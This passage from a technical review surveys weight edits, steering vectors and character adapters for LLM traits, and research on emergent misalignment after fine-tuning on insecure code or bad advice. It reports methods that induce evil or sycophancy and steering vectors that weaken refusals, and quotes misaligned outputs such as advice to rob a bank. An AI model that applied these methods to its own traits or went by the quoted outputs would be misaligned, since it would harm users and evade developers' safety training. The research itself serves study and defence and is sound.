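The activation steering in this comparison added one refusal vector to every prompt, so its many false refusals are unsurprising. The effects of both weight edits depend on the input, so the edits could leave responses to harmless prompts mostly unchanged. Kasliwal and colleagues roughly matched the methods on refusals of harmful prompts, but they also capped refusals of harmless prompts when choosing the strength of the restricted edit. Part of that edit's advantage may therefore come from tuning. Refusal is also an easy target for this kind of selection because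 it begins with a few stock phrases. A trait such as sycophancy, which affects a whole answer, may depend on more of the network.

### Weight edits without fine-tuning

Both kinds of weight difference require at least one fine-tuned copy of the model per trait. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues instead build a weight edit from a persona vector, using only activations recorded while the model runs.

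Take a matrix W that writes to the residual stream, and let s̄ be the steering vector for its output, scaled to length 1. Let μ be the average input that W receives on the examples behind the steering vector. Singular value decomposition rewrites W as a sum of simple pieces,

W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

where each piece maps one input direction vᵢ to one output direction uᵢ and multiplies it by a strength σᵢ. The edit keeps the input directions and strengths but replaces every output direction with s̄:

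ΔW = s̄qᵀ, where q = Σ sign(μᵀvᵢ)σᵢvᵢ

The new matrix is W + αΔW. For an input h, the edit adds α(qᵀh)s̄ to the output, so the push always lies along the steering vector and its size depends on the input. A matrix of this form has rank one. The construction has three useful properties:

- The edit has the same overall size as W, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. A coefficient of 0.04 therefore means a change 4% as large as the matrix, whichever layer it is in.
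- On the average input μ, the edit pushes towards the trait. The signs in q make every term of qᵀμ equal to σᵢ|μᵀvᵢ|, which cannot be negative.
- Adding two edits gives the same result as adding their steering vectors first and converting the sum, provided both use the same μ. In practice the team estimates μ separately for each trait, so this holds only approximately.

For a small example, let W stretch the first coordinate by 2 and leave the second unchanged, let μ = (1, −0.5), and let s̄ = (1, 0) represent flattery. Then q = (2, −1), and the edit is

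ΔW = [2 −1; 0 0]

Both W and ΔW have size √5. With α = 0.04, the average input gains 0.04 × 2.5 = 0.1 units of flattery. The input (0.5, 1) gains nothing, and (−1, 0) loses 0.08. The second property therefore holds on average, but individual inputs far from the average can change in the opposite direction.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, also convert steering vectors into rank-one edits, but they treat each attention head and each feed-forward neuron separately. For a component with matrix Wᵢ, average input μᵢ and steering vector vᵢ, they first measure how well its average output aligns with the trait:

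gᵢ = cos(vᵢ, Wᵢμᵢ)

They then set the size of the edit to

λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) × max(|gᵢ| − ρa, 0) / [ρ(1 − a)]

where ρ and a are settings that limit the total amount of editing. With ρ = 0.5 and a = 0.4, a component with an alignment of 0.5 receives an edit of size 1, one at −0.35 receives −0.5, and one at 0.1 receives none. The edit itself is λᵢv̂ᵢk̂ᵢᵀ, where v̂ᵢ is the steering vector and k̂ᵢ is Wᵢᵀvᵢ, both scaled to length 1.

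This edit is a multiple of v̂ᵢv̂ᵢᵀWᵢ, the same form as embedded projection steering, but Steer2Edit also selects which components to change. In effect, it amplifies the trait in components that already promote it and damps it in those that oppose it. The pattern of edits shows where a behaviour resides. Sun, Yan and colleagues found that the best edits for truthfulness and for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) fell mostly on a few attention heads. Shortening a model's reasoning required edits to feed-forward neurons across many layers.

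In the Steer2Edit paper's own tests, Steer2Edit beat the strongest of three activation steering methods by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness when performance on other tasks was matched. Contrastive activation addition came close to Steer2Edit on jailbreaks in one model, Mistral-7B, but did much worse on the other goals.

### Five methods on the same traits

Perin and colleagues compared the conversions with activation steering, ordinary task vectors and contrastive weight steering on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The traits were evil, hallucination and sycophancy. To induce a trait, they tried various strengths and settings and kept the version with the highest trait score among those with a coherence score of at least 70 out of 100. Each cell below gives the trait score (higher means a stronger effect), then MMLU, then GSM8K, rounded to whole numbers.

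| Inducing a trait | Unmodified | Activation steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free | Task vector | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0 / 68 / 77 | 14 / 67 / 76 | 27 / 63 / 75 | 63 / 68 / 76 | 96 / 65 / 60 | 91 / 68 / 74 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17 / 68 / 77 | 62 / 67 / 73 | 89 / 64 / 76 | 99 / 68 / 73 | 95 / 66 / 76 | 99 / 63 / 36 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 4 / 68 / 77 | 64 / 67 / 75 | 81 / 63 / 74 | 95 / 68 / 75 | 90 / 66 / 76 | 87 / 68 / 77 |
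| Qwen, evil | 0 / 72 / 79 | 9 / 72 / 78 | 5 / 64 / 54 | 62 / 72 / 79 | 74 / 72 / 74 | 66 / 72 / 77 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11 / 72 / 79 | 89 / 72 / 72 | 94 / 63 / 77 | 100 / 71 / 74 | 74 / 71 / 80 | 100 / 71 / 64 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4 / 72 / 79 | 90 / 72 / 76 | 50 / 65 / 72 | 90 / 72 / 77 | 60 / 72 / 78 | 91 / 72 / 64 |

To suppress a trait, the team reversed the sign of each chosen edit without retuning its strength. Unmodified models show little evil or sycophancy to suppress, so the team used system prompts to instruct the models to display the trait. In this table, lower trait scores mean stronger suppression.

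| Suppressing a trait | Unmodified | Activation steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free | Task vector | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95 / 68 / 77 | 59 / 69 / 75 | 0 / 64 / 77 | 0 / 68 / 77 | 9 / 68 / 76 | 2 / 68 / 77 |
| Llama, hallucination | 98 / 68 / 77 | 79 / 67 / 77 | 5 / 64 / 75 | 2 / 68 / 79 | 26 / 67 / 76 | 3 / 64 / 0 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92 / 68 / 77 | 54 / 68 / 76 | 5 / 62 / 73 | 15 / 68 / 77 | 32 / 67 / 77 | 25 / 68 / 78 |
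| Qwen, evil | 70 / 72 / 79 | 13 / 72 / 78 | 0 / 70 / 76 | 0 / 72 / 78 | 24 / 72 / 80 | 0 / 71 / 16 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 80 / 72 / 79 | 39 / 71 / 74 | 34 / 24 / 1 | 0 / 70 / 73 | 34 / 72 / 77 | 0 / 71 / 75 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 65 / 72 / 79 | 11 / 71 / 76 | 4 / 69 / 73 | 3 / 72 / 79 | 10 / 72 / 80 | 6 / 71 / 80 |

The training-free method performed best overall. In all twelve tests, it stayed within 2.1 points of the unmodified model on MMLU and within 6 points on GSM8K, and it usually had a strong effect on the trait. Weight differences from fine-tuning were better at inducing evil, which the unmodified models rarely show. The training-free method also induced all three traits in two other models, Gemma-4-E2B and Ministral-3-14B, with trait scores between 69 and 96.

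The weight edit's advantage over activation steering in the main comparison may partly reflect the number of layers changed, since steering was applied at one layer and the edit at between six and 17 layers. Perin and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Llama with both methods at layer 16 and a range of strengths. The weight edit still changed the trait more for a given drop in MMLU score. They attribute this to storing the intervention in the weights, but storage alone would not change what the model computes. A more specific explanation is that the weight edit's effect varies with the input, while steering adds the same vector regardless of input.

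#### Where mathematics collapses

Contrastive weight steering suppressed hallucination in Llama almost completely, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.10% to 0.30%. When it suppressed evil in Qwen, GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.54% to 15.69%. MMLU accuracy fell by only four points in Llama and one in Qwen, so checking MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage. An edit that disrupts how a model writes can sharply lower GSM8K accuracy but barely change MMLU accuracy, because GSM8K requires several lines of working and a final number, while MMLU only requires picking an answer. But the experiments did not establish why these two models failed.

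Checking coherence would not have revealed the Qwen failure either, because the edited model's replies to the prompts meant to elicit evil scored 87, well above the threshold of 70. That threshold was used only to choose settings for induction. Nobody applied it again after reversing the edits, and Llama's coherence after hallucination suppression was 65. Steer2Edit's failure on Qwen was more obvious, with a coherence of 0.09 and an MMLU score at about the level of guessing. Its trait score of 34 comes from broken text, so it doesn't show that the model invents facts moderately often.

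Large multipliers may have contributed. The tuning procedure multiplied the contrastive difference by 4 or 6 for Llama and by 10 to 18 for Qwen, which moves the weights much further than the distance between the two fine-tuned copies. But multiplier size does not explain everything, because Qwen still scored 75 on GSM8K after suppression with the largest multiplier, 18. A fairer test would retune each method's strength for suppression and require a minimum GSM8K score as well as coherence.

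#### Unfamiliar situations

The main tables give little evidence of how the edits would behave on unfamiliar material. Perin and colleagues estimated μ from the same kind of data they used for evaluation. The suppression tests measure how well a model resists an instruction to be evil or sycophantic, so they don't cover cases where no one gives that instruction, such as when a user seeks praise over a long conversation.

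The team tested only the training-free edit on other datasets, so the results don't show which method generalizes best. In Llama, 11 of 12 scores moved in the expected direction, but the changes were small. Subtracting the sycophancy edit, which had cut the score from 92 to 15 in the main test, reduced sycophancy from 91.2% to 88.2% on philosophy questions and from 83.5% to 75.3% on politics questions. Subtracting the hallucination edit raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 37.6% to 39.2%. In Qwen, neither adding nor subtracting the edit had the expected effect on political sycophancy.

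Results also vary within the familiar material, which the averages obscure. After task-vector suppression, Qwen's average evil score was 24, with a standard deviation of 34 across prompts. The team reports that intermediate scores often arise because some prompts still produce the trait strongly and others barely produce it. When suppression is used as a safety measure, the prompts where it fails matter more than the average.

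### Combining edits

Perin and colleagues tested composition by adding the suppression edits for all three traits (evil, hallucination and sycophancy). The trait scores below are in that order.

| Method | Llama traits | Llama GSM8K | Qwen traits | Qwen GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95 / 98 / 92 | 77 | 70 / 80 / 65 | 79 |
| Activation steering | 17 / 56 / 28 | 55 | 1 / 29 / 3 | 6 |
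| Steer2Edit | 1 / 12 / 2 | 32 | 2 / 36 / 11 | 4 |
| Training-free | 0 / 2 / 2 | 79 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 70 |
| Task vectors | 0 / 45 / 6 | 33 | 3 / 32 / 7 | 74 |
| Contrastive | 0 / 6 / 6 | 2 | 0 / 0 / 7 | 61 |

The training-free edits combined best, partly because the traits overlap. In Qwen, the hallucination edit alone reduced evil from 70 to 0 and sycophancy from 65 to 7, which a developer who wanted to change only one of these traits would regard as a side effect. In Llama, the combined edit lowered the coherence of replies to the sycophancy prompts from 89 to 61. The GSM8K score didn't reflect this drop and rose slightly.

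Adding weight edits together does not simply add their effects on behaviour. With contrastive steering, Qwen scored 16 on GSM8K after the evil edit, 22 after the evil and sycophancy edits together, and 61 after all three. The other two edits partly reversed the drop caused by the evil edit, so tests of single edits could not have predicted the combined result.

Kunda and colleagues address such interactions with an extra term. For two LoRA updates with strengths s₁ and s₂, their merged update is

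ΔW = s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + ηs₁s₂R

The correction R has no effect unless both behaviours are active. The team trains R so that the merged model's next-token probabilities match a blend of those from the separately adapted models. They then choose η partly to make the activations change as linearly as possible with s₁ and s₂, because this makes conversion to steering vectors more accurate.

In tests on writing styles, the correction raised the success rate of the merged weights by 1.7 percentage points to 79.9%, and that of the derived steering vectors by 3.8 points to 46.4%. Most of the gain for the vectors came from Qwen. The gap between weights and vectors depended on the style. Vectors produced bullet points 66% of the time, compared with 94% for merged weights, but elaborate analogies only 20% of the time, compared with 75%. Adding a single vector at one layer may be enough to start a list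 but not to organize a whole answer around an analogy.

Adila and colleagues proved that steering and weight changes can express different functions, so some loss is unavoidable in general. First-order steering is useful because a developer who already has LoRA updates can derive vectors from them and switch behaviours on or off during a conversation without changing the weights. Keeping the weight updates themselves is better when the developer wants the strongest and most reliable effect. All three behaviours were matters of style, so the results may not carry over to honesty or sycophancy.

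### Ten personality adapters

In *Persona Cartography* (2026), researchers tested weight arithmetic on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They trained ten LoRA adapters, one to amplify each trait and one to suppress it. A teacher model, guided by a short description of the trait, wrote a preferred and a rejected reply to each prompt. After preference training on these pairs, the researchers trained the adapted model further on its own reflections about its character and on conversations with itself. *PERSONA* describes similar arithmetic on activation vectors for the high and low ends of the same five traits.

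A LoRA adapter is already a weight difference, so the researchers could multiply it by any number and add it to others. Across six models with 4 to 32 billion weights, each adapter moved its own trait fairly steadily as its strength increased, and combinations were roughly additive. Gemma-3-27B tends to express growing frustration when it is given an impossible puzzle. The neuroticism suppressor reduced this, and the neuroticism amplifier multiplied by −1 had a similar effect. The trait effects remained strong even when the researchers reduced the adapters from rank 64 to rank one, which fits with the success of the rank-one edits built from steering vectors.

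Each adapter shifted its target trait the most, but it also shifted the other four. The teacher may have associated some traits with each other when it wrote the examples, and the Big Five are also correlated in people. Capability depended on the total strength of the combined adapters. In Llama-3.1-8B with five adapters active, MMLU scores fell little up to a total strength of about 2, where 1 is the strength of a single adapter as trained. Losses were much more likely beyond that point, though they varied with the choice of adapters. Larger models lost less capability.

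#### Effects on harmful compliance

Personality changes also affected safety. Reducing agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests, although a less agreeable model might be expected to refuse more of them. The training material described agreeableness as including altruism as well as trust and compliance, so the suppressor may have weakened the model's concern for other people along with its readiness to go along with requests.

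Increasing agreeableness instead reduced compliance with jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Adding the conscientiousness amplifier resulted in fewer successful jailbreaks with little increase in false refusals. This is the study's best argument for having several adjustable traits, because no single adapter achieved both. These results also mean that a developer cannot judge an adapter's safety from the name of its trait. The compliance tests covered only Llama-3.1-8B.

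#### How far an adapter depends on its model

The researchers trained the adapters on models already trained as assistants. To test whether the adapters depended on this, they blended the weights of an assistant model with those of its base model, the version before assistant training, and applied the adapters to the blends. The adapters still worked on a blend only 25% of the way from base to assistant. Results got worse closer to the base model, but this might be because such models have difficulty with questionnaires rather than because the adapters failed. The test covered only blends of two closely related sets of weights, so it does not show that an adapter would still work after a different kind of fine-tuning.

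#### The control adapter

The researchers also trained a control adapter with the same procedure and an instruction not to vary any of the five traits. This adapter changed how often Llama apologized after a user wrongly told it that it had made a mistake, almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. The procedure itself was therefore not neutral, and comparing the amplifier only with the unmodified model would have led the researchers to wrongly attribute most of its effect on apologies to agreeableness.

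The weights also showed a shared change. Each amplifier pointed broadly away from its suppressor, as the arithmetic requires, but one direction in weight space separated all ten adapters from the unmodified model. Contrastive subtraction should remove this kind of shared change. However, when the researchers shifted the adapters along that direction to try to improve them, the traits disappeared. This does not refute the contrastive method, because the shift was not the same as subtracting a suppressor from an amplifier. But it suggests that the changes that training makes to every copy may be harder to separate from those that produce each trait than the two-weight example implies.

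## Fine-tuning a trait into a model, and why it spreads

Task vectors, contrastive differences and personality adapters all depend on fine-tuning, which can change a model's behavior in situations well outside the training examples. Developers want some of this generalization, because they cannot write an example for every possible conversation. But a few thousand examples of a single bad habit can also change how a model behaves on subjects that don't appear in the examples.

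### Training a character on purpose

Companies that build chatbots use fine-tuning to give them a character. Anthropic, for example, has tried to make its models curious and open-minded, but it has not published the full procedure. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open version. They gave 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving, sycophantic and deliberately harmful ones, to each of three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each character:

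1. A researcher writes a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. One statement for the humorous character is about joking over its own imperfections.
2. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. Preference training then teaches it to favour the teacher's replies over its own.
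3. The resulting model writes about itself. It produces 10,000 replies to ten reflective prompts, such as a request for a long biography, and 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides. The researchers fine-tune it on these 12,000 texts.

The second stage uses direct preference optimization. For a prompt x with a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋, the training error is

L = −log σ(β[log (p(y₊|x) / p₀(y₊|x)) − log (p(y₋|x) / p₀(y₋|x))])

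where p₀ is the starting model, p is the model in training, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is 0.1 here. The error starts at 0.69. If the log-probability of the preferred reply rises by 10 and that of the rejected reply falls by 10, the bracket equals 20 and the error drops to 0.13. Only the comparison counts, so the error would also fall if both replies became less likely but the rejected one fell further. Maiya and colleagues add a term that rewards the preferred replies directly. They also add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.

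The third stage supplies details that the constitution leaves out. For instance, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The second and third stages each produce a LoRA adapter, and the team adds the two, so the finished character is a product of weight arithmetic. The ten adapters in *Persona Cartography* came from much the same steps.

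A model's description of its own personality is a poor guide to how people perceive it, so Maiya and colleagues measured behaviour. In each test, they offered the model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge identified the trait from the reply, and the team ranked the traits using 25,000 such judgements. Training towards human flourishing and training towards love for all living beings both suppressed traits such as arrogance, but the first made the model more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic. The harmful character was more argumentative and less remorseful. Training also raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. GLM 4.5 Air wrote the preferred replies for all three models and also judged the results, so some of this convergence may reflect a shared teacher. The team reports that the trained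 characters withstood hostile prompts better than characters set by steering or a system prompt.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, mentions answers that praised dictators or recommended committing crimes. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

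The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's group chose the eight questions after the fact because they showed interesting behaviour, but had registered the 48 in advance. The 6% figure is therefore the better estimate of how far the effect spread, although neither set represents ordinary use.

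Two control experiments suggested that flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. The educational version used almost the same code, but its replies no longer implied that their writer was willing to harm the user. This contrast did not hold when Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and the educational versions did so 4.5–8.0% of the time.

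In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect with other kinds of data by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible as the ordinary one, so the effect does not depend on prior safety training.

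### Why the general solution may be easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. The training data do not require this, because they contain no examples of how to behave elsewhere. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers is

s = 3a + bx

where x is 1 for medical prompts and 0 for all others, and training can adjust a and b, which both start at zero. Here a is a general disposition that the model already represents strongly, which is why it is multiplied by 3, while b is a new rule that applies only to medicine. If every training example is medical and calls for s = 2, any values with 3a + b = 2 fit the data perfectly. A purely narrow solution would be a = 0 and b = 2. But gradient descent adjusts each number in proportion to its effect on s, so it arrives at a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. The model then scores 2 on medical prompts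 and 1.8 on everything else.

The change that gradient descent finds is also less than a third as large as the narrow one, measured by the square root of the sum of squares. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data would force *a* to zero and leave only the narrow solution. Penalizing changes in the model's answers on other subjects would also push *a* toward zero.

Real networks are far more complicated, but Soligo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about them in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They compared the general and narrow solutions on measures of efficiency and stability and found the general one much easier to reach. They also studied how a KL-divergence penalty during fine-tuning could produce updates that avoid broad misalignment. Such updates exist, but ordinary training does little to favor them.

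Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find a narrow solution without using a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, looking for one that fitted the training data at least as well as another but left the model better aligned elsewhere. On 320 questions about harm, the largest such advantage was about 2 points out of 100. On only 24 questions, it was about 14 to 17 points, so a small test could easily have made a useless schedule look safe. In most of their combinations of model and dataset, misalignment increased as training error fell.

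Loss of earlier safety training may also contribute. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions and found some broad misalignment even with the most upvoted answers, though less than with the most downvoted ones.

### Persona features

If a general disposition is easier to learn, it may be because the model already has one. The OpenAI team looked for one using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, or feature, tends to correspond to a recognizable theme. The team trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o and obtained 2.1 million features.

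They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and kept the 1,000 whose activity increased most. They then added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o, adjusting its strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and identified the ten that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting these features from the activations of misaligned models made the models behave better.

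The strongest feature, "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several others represented sarcasm or satire, including one for sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during its original training on human text. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes the fine-tuning examples more likely and so lowers the training error, but it also strengthens that character's other bad habits.

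Results from reinforcement learning gave this explanation some independent support. The team rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for inaccurate answers in narrow fields. The reward was a single number, which contains much less information than a written example, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. This suggests training was selecting something the model already represented. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to personas such as a "bad boy".

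The ten features explain the overall rate of misalignment better than its details. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less factually accurate, whereas adding some of the sarcasm features did reduce its accuracy. Models trained on different datasets misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any one model's pattern. The team also chose the features partly for their ability to cause misalignment, so the finding that subtracting them reduced misalignment is more informative than the finding that adding them caused it.

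Nadaf found a related structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the 14-billion-weight Qwen model read the same replies after a system prompt that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or cautious, so the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. He extracted four directions for each of four fields, and the sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. The experiment does not show whether he had removed a general bad character or the capacity to represent any bad adviser.

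### How common the effect is

Emergent misalignment from insecure code is less common than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the bad examples from that of fine-tuning in general. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. In DeepSeek-V3.1's completions of that sentence, the speaker ended the friendship after secure-code training but made a threat at gunpoint after insecure-code training.

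The effect reappeared in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one of two runs. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. If this pattern holds, results from small models will understate the risk in large ones.

The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that showed the effect, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier checkpoint at which the model had learned at least 90% of the task but showed no significant misalignment. In the other two, the models had learned 75% and 87% of the task. OpenAI does not give outside users access to checkpoints in this way, so for GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate to 3% of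 the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

A checkpoint without significant misalignment may still have changed internally. In OpenAI experiments that mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers first appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. These tests varied the data rather than the length of training, but they suggest a developer who relies on early stopping should monitor activations as well as answers.

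Early stopping failed with medical advice. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned on the same test, on average after learning about 39% of the task, and no checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the task. Some of the test sentences concern safety and harm, so the score partly measures the behaviour the models were trained to show. The finding that 2 of 12 models were affected applies to insecure code and should not be read as a general rate. Other researchers have used advice data to produce misaligned answers 40% of the time in a model with only 14 billion weights.

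*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect brittle. Narrow fine-tuning produced misalignment, but the results were highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Differences in reply length largely explained an apparently instant reversal.

### Predicting where misalignment will appear

Even a badly affected model misbehaves on some prompts and not others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the original model's activations predict which ones. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the activation for each of 822 prompts from real chatbot users and the average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared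 with −0.07 for the original models. The team averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. Both choices make the correlation look stronger, so distance may predict the harmfulness of answers to individual prompts less well.

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict alignment scores for individual prompts, with more modest success. The model's activations before narrow fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in scores after it. A prompt's score after fine-tuning also correlated weakly, at about 0.3, with its score on the base model. The original model therefore influences where misalignment appears, but the fine-tuning data matter too, because different narrow datasets produce different scores.

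How far misalignment spreads appears to depend more on the task the user asks for than on the subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built training sets for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. So a model trained on bad medical advice is more likely to give harmful financial advice than to write harmful summaries of medical texts. In an artificial language where the team controlled how well a model had learned each task, better-learned tasks spread misalignment further, though this comparison had only six tasks.

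Li and colleagues also found that the effect depends on format. They rewrote bad medical advice as code that returned the same advice, and insecure code as answers to people seeking help. Changing only the format altered the rate of misalignment by about half on average, and the advice format produced more misalignment. Insecure code may be a weak cause of misalignment partly because programming requests look so different from the test questions.

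They also argue that these results refute the persona explanation. When they used a system prompt to make the original models evil, harmfulness did not depend consistently on distance from the training data, unlike in the fine-tuned models. This rules out fine-tuning switching a model completely into the character that such a prompt produces. But fine-tuning could strengthen a persona feature that becomes more active on some prompts than others, which would produce the same dependence on distance.

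Li and colleagues have stronger evidence against a single, universal direction. Soligo and colleagues (2025) had found that models fine-tuned on different bad-advice datasets shifted in similar directions, and that removing a direction found in one model improved others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that this left open whether the same internal components were responsible. Li and colleagues also found similar directions for medical and financial advice (cosine 0.77), but almost no similarity between medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. A developer therefore cannot assume that removing a direction found in one misaligned model will repair another.

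### Broad misalignment without changing the weights

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether activation steering can cause emergent misalignment as fine-tuning does, by turning the effect of narrow fine-tuning into a steering vector. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. They then added three times this difference to the original model's activations at two to four middle layers, while it read a new prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its reply.

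The table shows how often each model gave a coherent, harmful reply to 313 requests for help with things like crime and disinformation.

| Model | Unmodified | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Unmodified, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
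| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% |

The steered models complied more often than the fine-tuned models that supplied the vectors, and their replies contained less irrelevant code. A vector from a model trained on secure code, added with the same multiplier at the same layers, produced no harmful replies in Qwen3.5-27B. The team did not match the lengths of the two vectors, so the difference may reflect length as well as direction. The secure-code model itself complied with 9.9% of the requests, so its average shift in activations evidently did not capture everything that fine-tuning had changed.

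The steering in the table used three times the average difference, so the table does not compare interventions of equal strength. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B that steered the first 16 layers, the unscaled difference produced harmful replies 0.3% of the time. The rate rose to 37.4% at 2.5 times the difference, then fell to 12.8% at three times and zero at five times, where almost all the text was incoherent. The rate also depended on which layers were steered. At triple strength, steering layers 22 to 25 produced harmful replies 33.6% of the time in one test and 23.3% in the main comparison, while steering only the last two of those layers gave 0.3%.

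The requests also sought harmful help directly, whereas Betley's group asked open-ended questions that did not call for harmful answers. Cao and colleagues note that emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, since an affected model may refuse direct requests for harmful help and still offer malicious opinions unprompted. Their experiment shows that a vector from coding data can weaken refusals across many subjects, but not that it gives a model a generally bad character.

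When Nadaf added his reckless-speaker directions to the untouched Qwen model, the rate of misaligned answers to open-ended questions rose steadily with the directions' strength, from zero to 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size had no effect. However, he derived these directions by contrasting reckless and cautious speakers in several fields, so they were broad from the start. In a closer parallel to the insecure-code experiment, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) optimized a steering vector to make a model write vulnerable code and found that the vector also made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other steering vectors have generalized much less across subjects.

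A narrow intervention can therefore have broad effects without changing the weights. How broad they are seems to depend on which directions in activation space the intervention affects, and fine-tuning and steering can affect the same ones. Nadaf also tried to prevent fine-tuning from changing two types of weight matrix along his directions, but the misalignment rate barely changed (26.6% compared with 26.7%). Training can apparently produce the same behaviour through other changes to the weights. Fine-tuning carries an additional risk because the developer specifies only the examples, and training may produce a broad change that nobody chose. A developer can inspect a steering vector in advance, but its name and source do not show how broad its effects will be. A vector built to change how a model writes code needs testing on medical advice and open-ended questions as much as a fine-tuned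 model does.

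## Steering during training to keep a trait out of the weights

Training data often combine traits a developer wants with ones they don't. A set of medical conversations may teach a model useful facts along with a habit of making facts up, and ordinary fine-tuning puts both into the weights. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, also proposed preventative steering to keep the habit out. The developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it when training ends. The model shows more of the trait while it trains, but the finished model usually shows less of it than one trained on the same data without the vector.

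### How preventative steering works

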